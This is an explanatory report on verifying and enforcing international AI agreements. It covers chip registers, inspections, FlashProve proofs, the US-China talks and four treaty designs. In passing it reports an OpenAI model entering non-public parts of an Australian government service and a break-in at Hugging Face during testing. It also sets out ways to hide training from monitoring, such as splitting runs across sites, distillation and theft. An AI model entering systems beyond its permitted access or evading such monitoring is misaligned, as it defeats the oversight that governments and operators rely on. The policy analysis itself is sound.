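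Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Three companies produce nearly all of the special memory they need. A government can therefore monitor the few factories that make the chips and the limited number of very large data centers that use them. China is developing its own supply, so any count of chips that leaves out Chinese factories will become less complete.

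### What each tool could establish

| Tool | What it could show | What it would miss | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centers are and roughly how big | What the chips are doing | In use by researchers |
| International chip register | How many chips each owner has | Smuggled or secretly made chips | Design |
| Chips that report their location | Whether a chip has moved | Chips whose owners turn the feature off | Optional software from Nvidia |
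| Site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and how they are connected | Undeclared sites | Design |
| Checks on training | Whether a run matched its declaration | Training on undeclared chips | Design, partly tried out in research |
| Proof of which model answered | Whether a reply came from the declared model | Other models running elsewhere | Working prototype |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and what they are for | Anything insiders don't know or dare not report | Legal protection in some places, including California |

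A chip register would work like the accounts for plutonium and share their main weakness. If factories made 10 million AI chips a year and the register failed to account for 1 percent, the missing 100,000 chips would be enough for three of the training runs described above. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

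*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what AI chips are used for, which counting them does not reveal. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would later rerun short stretches of the training to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would point to a secret one.

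Checking a random sample of registered chips can be a very effective way to detect cheating with them. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 500 at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. These checks would not detect a run that used only unregistered chips.

Whistleblowers can fill some of that gap, as defectors did for the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programs. A large secret AI project would need many engineers, any of whom might talk. They are less likely to talk in a country that severely punishes whistleblowers, and other governments cannot control when someone comes forward.

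### What makes compute a weaker guide

**Better algorithms.** Monitoring compute can delay a capability but can't hold it back indefinitely, because better algorithms reduce the compute required. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a result that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. A fixed limit on compute would soon permit what it was meant to prevent, and a limit that kept falling would eventually apply to universities and ordinary businesses.

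**Training at many sites.** Chips that train a model together have usually had to sit close to one another because they exchange so much data. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, and matched the results of the standard method. A developer could in principle split the run of 32,000 chips among 32 sites, each drawing about 1.4 megawatts, too little to stand out in satellite images. The run would still need all the chips, so splitting it would hide it from satellites more easily than from a chip register.

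**Copying.** In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues improved an existing open model by training it on 1,000 worked examples from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The open model had already needed a large training run, but monitoring that looks for big data centers would not detect the second step. Distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps anyone get ahead, so limits on the leading models would also slow those who copy them. Theft is worse, because the thief gets all of a model's abilities, and even a model with a trillion parameters fits on a few terabytes of disk.

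Once a model is trained, its owner can achieve more with it, without further training, by running thousands of copies and letting each think for longer. These copies can run in many ordinary data centers. This makes Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop the next one especially hard to monitor. The company would be allowed to own the model and keep its chips running, so no one could tell from counting chips whether it was following the rule. Someone would have to see which model its researchers were using, and for what.

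### Inspecting a data center without learning its secrets

The more an inspector has to see, the stronger the transparency–security trade-off becomes. Counting chips reveals little, and countries with satellites can already locate large data centers. Checking what the chips are used for could expose the model, the company's training methods, its customers' data and perhaps military work in the same building. The same chips serve commercial and military purposes, so AI's uses are hard to tell apart, and AI is part of many other activities. These are the two features that make dual-use technology hard to police.

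Anthropic's redactions suggest how much AI companies would resist inspection. The company voluntarily admitted a reviewer, but withheld evidence about its research from readers of the reviewer's report. It would have far more reason to object to inspectors who might pass what they saw to a Chinese competitor, and a Chinese company would have the same objection to inspectors who might pass information to an American one.

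One proposal is to borrow the rules for challenge inspections of chemical plants, which let the host cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors could count chips and trace cables but not look at screens. This would suit a limit on the number of chips, or a ban on connecting certain chips into a large cluster.

Cryptography could also help monitor AI agreements. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that uses such proofs to show which model produced a reply, and suggests that they could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. The operator first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model. It can then prove that each reply came from that model without revealing the model itself.

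Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve worked on a model with 400 billion parameters but needed 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as normal use. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. The developers proved the security of a mathematical version, but they have not guaranteed that the running code matches it.

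If an operator had to prove only one reply in 10,000, chosen at random by inspectors afterward, the extra computing would come to less than 1 percent. An operator that secretly used another model for 1 percent of its replies would almost certainly be caught after 1,000 such checks. But the proof covers only the replies the operator declares. Like the inspectors who found Iraq's declared uranium in order, a verifier could confirm every declared reply while a forbidden model ran in another building. FlashProve also doesn't show how a model was trained or what someone did with its answers.

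A third approach builds monitoring into hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes combining security features inside the chips, separate devices that watch the connections between them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. These layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but only after substantial research and development.

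Each side would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did, but a chip that reports to an international inspectorate would have a feature similar to the one that worried China. Monitoring devices separate from the chip are easier to trust because the two sides could design them together and make more than they need. Each side could then choose some at random to take apart, and install the rest. Governments could start developing these devices before they agree on any limits, since neither side would have to reveal a model or give up a chip to do so.

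## What international arrangements for AI exist, and what could hold them together?

Governments have not agreed on any limit on frontier AI that inspectors could check. Their meetings, declarations and planned channel for warnings are all voluntary, and a participant can leave any of them immediately without penalty. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how capable a model may become.

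| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they have agreed to do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes (2024) | Ten founding members, without China | Compare and improve tests of AI models | Each government funds its own institute |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (July 2026) | Open to all UN members | Discuss | The UN organizes it |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 22 countries at first | Support the principle of human control | Nothing to fund |
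| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | Exchange views and warn each other of serious incidents | Each government |
| Paris declaration (November 2026) | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by late November | Build a common system for testing models and publish results | Signatories, with no common fund announced |
| Bridgetown summit (November 2026) | Governments, companies and the UN | Call for talks on a common framework | Proposed fund for poorer countries |

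### Meetings and declarations

The network of AI institutes is the oldest of these. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. It was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have jointly tested models, for example on how they behave in different languages.

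The network of AI institutes resembles the asteroid warning network, whose members also share observations at little cost. But astronomers can observe an asteroid without anyone's permission, while an institute usually needs a company's consent to test that company's best model before release. Belonging to the AI network does not give an institute the power to demand access or delay a release.

The UN dialogue has much wider participation. At its first session, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build their own expertise (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*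 (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how much effort to put into the fund and the network.

In September, twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway made a stronger political statement, declaring that AI must stay under human control, as Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. This appears to be the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the Paris signatories later cited. The day after the declaration, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

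The Paris declaration of November 9 goes further because companies signed it too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. That first list did not include Google, Meta, any Chinese company, or the American or Chinese governments.

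The signatories promised to develop common technical standards for testing frontier models and to publish the results that are not sensitive. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent outside evaluation. This second promise commits a company to very little if its government sets no demanding standards.

Barbados and the United Nations hosted the Bridgetown summit two weeks later. By then, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at this year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In Bridgetown, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral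 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants them to develop it within a year.

AI does not yet have even an equivalent of the Vienna Convention of 1985, a treaty that committed its members to joint research but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China build the most capable models, so an agreement between them would matter more than any of these declarations. Their officials held a first round of AI talks in New York in September, as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). An earlier set of talks, under President Biden, ended after one meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

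Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the September talks with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the most important AI risks, and gave runaway agents and terrorists or criminals as examples, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. These risks threaten both governments, so they are a sensible place to start.

Trump and Xi Jinping approved the plan later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication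 between their militaries.

It is unclear whether officials held the session planned for November. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments had still not given a separate date for the session. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but this was not the working session on testing and alerts that Bessent had described. On November 24, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still referred to the next round only as scheduled for that month.

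The Shenzhen meeting produced two points of agreement. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump and Xi also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

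Neither country could easily check whether the other is keeping this promise, since a military could remove the human from a decision by changing its software. The promise may hold anyway, because commanders have their own reasons not to give a machine control of a war. Those reasons might weaken in a fast-moving battle, and if one country then broke the promise, the other would probably find out too late.

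The U.S. and Chinese governments also have not made clear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. An American warning to China about such a case might be useful, or China might think the case doesn't concern it.

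A hotline can be self-enforcing because both sides benefit if it stops them from mistaking an accident for an attack, and neither has to give up a weapon or a product. But it works only if officials use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may also hesitate to admit that it or one of its companies has lost control of an AI system, much as a country may hide an outbreak to avoid travel bans.

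Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent has said he expects the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest step, but it could start to settle what evidence each government would accept from the other.

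### The stalled talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks on military AI have produced little. For more than a decade, countries have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. On November 21 they agreed to continue for another two years and "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook.

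Activists say that Russia, the United States and other military powers blocked stronger language, although most countries supported work toward a treaty. The talks operate by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did when they agreed on a ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty could discourage the use of these weapons, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build them.

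### Could chips work like Montreal's trade measures?

Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Restricting trade in advanced chips is the obvious counterpart for AI, because developers need them and few companies can make them. American firms design most of them, though production depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and a few other countries. The United States has the most control over the supply, partly because it applies its export rules to many foreign products made with American technology.

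The United States uses this control to stay ahead of China rather than to get China into an agreement. In November, according to AsiaOne, the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers could get under license was still the H200, Nvidia's second-tier model. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

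An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose China loses 6 by joining an AI treaty and gains 8 from access to the best chips. These figures exclude the treaty's safety benefits, which China might enjoy whether or not it joins.

| American policy | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only for treaty members | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0 |
| No chips for China in any case | −6 | 0 |
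| Chips for everyone | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 |

Only the first policy gives China a reason to join the treaty. Under the second, which is closest to current policy, China loses the chips whether or not it joins.

Chip restrictions can also lose their effect. Long-lasting controls encourage a country to make its own chips, and once access to foreign chips is worth less than 6 to China, even the first policy stops working. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has time to offer chips in exchange for joining a treaty, but the offer will lose value each year.

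An exchange of this kind also has to bind the United States. Under the Montreal Protocol, every member that broke the rules risked losing trade. If the United States alone decided who could buy chips, no other country could withhold them to punish an American violation. In a fairer version, the supplying countries would apply the same published conditions to everyone. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would then have to restrict sales to American companies if the United States broke those conditions, which is hard to imagine while Taiwan relies on American support for its defense.

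China has some leverage of its own through rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced broad limits on exporting them, and within weeks China and the United States agreed to a truce in which each suspended some of its restrictions. The truce has lasted because each country can hurt the other. Attaching an AI agreement to it would give both sides a reason to comply, but any dispute over tariffs could then put the AI agreement at risk.

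One advantage of chips as a reward is that developers need a steady supply of them. A supplier can deliver a batch each quarter and stop if the buyer breaks its promises, so neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. But the buyer would keep the chips it already had, so cutting off supply would take months or years to have much effect.

### Closing markets to unsafe models

Even countries that make no chips could jointly refuse to buy unsafe AI. At Bridgetown, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris declaration to get market access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The European Union already sets conditions for general-purpose models sold there, wherever the developer is based, and can fine violators up to 3 percent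 of their worldwide revenue.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants small countries to have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and would make it a condition of sale. A small country has little bargaining power on its own, but a seller would find it harder to refuse a condition that many buyers put in their contracts.

This approach would work even if the United States and China refused to sign any agreement, because it puts pressure on companies directly. But it can work only where a company needs the customers. Officials can inspect refrigerators at the border, but anyone can download an open model, and a developer may use its most dangerous system only internally. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any sale. Market rules are therefore better suited to addressing the misuse of commercial products than the danger of losing control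 during development.

### Sharing models and compute

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund gave developing countries a reason to join by paying the extra cost of complying. For AI, governments could offer money, access to models or computing power. Guterres' proposed fund is the nearest equivalent, and in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion for it. The Bridgetown participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

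These proposals would help countries use AI but do not yet require much in return. The Multilateral Fund paid factories to stop using particular chemicals, but most countries that would benefit from the AI fund have no frontier developer to restrain. Their cooperation could still matter later, since a company facing strict rules at home might move its data centers to a country without such rules. A country already receiving benefits could lose them if it did not cooperate.

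These countries can also offer testing. allAfrica reports that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A country that tests a model in its own language may find failures that the developer missed, and fixing them could help users elsewhere.

The form of the benefit matters because some kinds are easier to withdraw. A company can make online access to its model conditional because it can cut off a customer, but it cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded. Countries that depend on a foreign company for access, however, may see this as a form of control. Mottley wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and online access alone would not allow that.

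Sharing could also spread dangerous abilities. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. With AI, keeping a shared pool of chips small can limit this danger. A regional pool of 1,000 H100 chips, for example, would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but it could run existing models for hospitals and universities. Better algorithms will let a small pool do more, so a pool that is safe today may need limits on its use later.

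Competition between donors weakens any safety conditions they set. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. The United States has a program to promote exports of American AI. A country that dislikes one side's safety conditions can turn to the other, unless both sides set the same ones. The Multilateral Fund did not have this problem, because industrialized countries paid into it together.

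A fund would probably not persuade the United States or China to stop racing. The amounts are far too small, and a lack of money is not the main reason either government hesitates. China might agree in exchange for better access to chips. The United States would mainly want assurance that China was not secretly moving ahead, which only verification could provide.

### Four designs for a treaty

Researchers and company executives have proposed several ways to combine these elements. The designs differ mainly in what would keep countries in.

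| Design | Main model | Who has to start it | Why a country would stay in |
|---|---|---|---|
| An IAEA for AI | Nuclear inspections | Countries with frontier developers | Access to technology in return for inspections |
| Certification of countries | Aviation and banking standards | Large markets and chip suppliers | Trade with other certified countries |
| A conditional treaty | Regular assessments followed by action | Countries with frontier developers | Little to give up unless testers find a serious danger |
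| A halt on the most capable systems | Arms control between great powers | The United States and China | Fear that the other side would resume |

#### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Projects above a certain level of capability or computing power would fall under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used them.

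The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a limited precedent for an AI agency. It lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and most of the other members had none to give up. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading countries first, and it would have more power than the IAEA, which can only report violations. The United States and China would both have reason to refuse, and each could veto punishment in the Security Council.

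Supporters can answer that the IAEA started small. Governments set it up in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and gave it stronger powers after Iraq deceived it. An AI agency could begin by counting chips and comparing tests, and take on more as governments came to trust it. This is a reasonable way to build an institution, but it took the IAEA decades, and some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research in 2027.

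#### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would qualify if its own laws and regulators met minimum standards for civilian AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialized chips to those countries. Both restrictions could be conditions for certification.

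This is the design that most resembles the Montreal Protocol, because each new member makes it more costly for the others to stay out. The paper's models include the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, cannot legally bind countries, but banks are wary of customers from the countries it lists, so governments work hard to get off its lists.

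Restricting the proposal to civilian AI makes it easier to accept, since inspectors would not need to enter military sites. But a government could then continue the most dangerous work under a military label, and the same model may have both civilian and military uses. Trager and his coauthors leave military AI to other agreements, which is defensible because aviation standards are useful even though they do not cover fighter aircraft. Still, an uncontrolled military system could harm everyone as badly as a civilian one, so certification could not be the only safeguard.

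The import ban would also be hard to apply. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and almost any product might soon be designed partly with AI. A ban on foreign AI services and chips would be narrower and easier to enforce. It would miss some trade, but it might still cost an uncertified country enough to matter.

#### A conditional treaty

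In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose closer oversight of any AI development above a compute threshold. A network of government institutes would supervise audits of the models and of each company's security and management. The institutes could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable.

Two governments that disagree about the danger could both find such a treaty attractive. Suppose a country would lose 40 units of value from a pause. A government that sees only a 5 percent chance that the institutes will ever order one expects to lose 2 units by signing, which it may accept in exchange for better relations or access to chips. A more worried government expects to lose more because it thinks a pause is more likely, but it also thinks the pause would prevent a much greater loss. They can sign for different reasons,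 provided they agree in advance on what would trigger a pause.

That trigger is the hard part because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is about to escape human control. Even with a test, a government whose company was ahead would have a strong reason to dispute an unwelcome result. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty about where the danger began was also enough to make cooperation fail.

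One remedy is to use several simple triggers, such as a successful escape from a test environment or the automation of a fixed share of AI research. Another is to let a company above the compute threshold continue only if the institutes explicitly approve. The second remedy works better under uncertainty but removes the treaty's main attraction, because a skeptical government would then expect the treaty to burden it often. In either case, today's institutes would need legal powers that their governments have not given them.

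#### A halt on the most capable systems

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from superintelligence, published the strictest of the four designs in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and prohibit research that moves toward superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI systems.

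The ban would start at training runs one hundredth the size of those at which California's frontier AI law takes effect. About 320 H100 chips could complete such a run in three months, so the proposal also requires owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit.

Such low limits make cheating slow, but they require governments to supervise many universities and ordinary businesses. The ban on research is even more intrusive, because a new algorithm can begin as a few pages of mathematics. Member countries would pressure non-members with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force. As with the punishments Baruch proposed in 1946, the threat of force is hard to believe when the offender has nuclear weapons.

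If one of the two leading countries broke a halt, the main penalty would be that the other resumed work. Whether that is enough to deter cheating depends on how quickly each can detect it. Suppose the halt is worth 20 to each country and secret work brings a gain of 2 a month. If its rival discovers the work after five months and ends the agreement, the cheater has gained 10 and lost 20. If the work stays hidden for a year, the cheater has gained 24 and lost 20. In this example, monitoring that found violations within ten months would be enough, but it would have to be faster if secret work could produce a decisive lead sooner.

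Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Both governments would have to believe that the danger is great, and China would also have to accept a halt that leaves American companies ahead. The strongest reply is that political will can change faster than technology. Ozone negotiators agreed to a 50 percent cut and, three years later, to a complete phase-out. Work on chip registers and monitoring devices would therefore help even governments that reject a halt now, because they could act sooner if they changed their minds.
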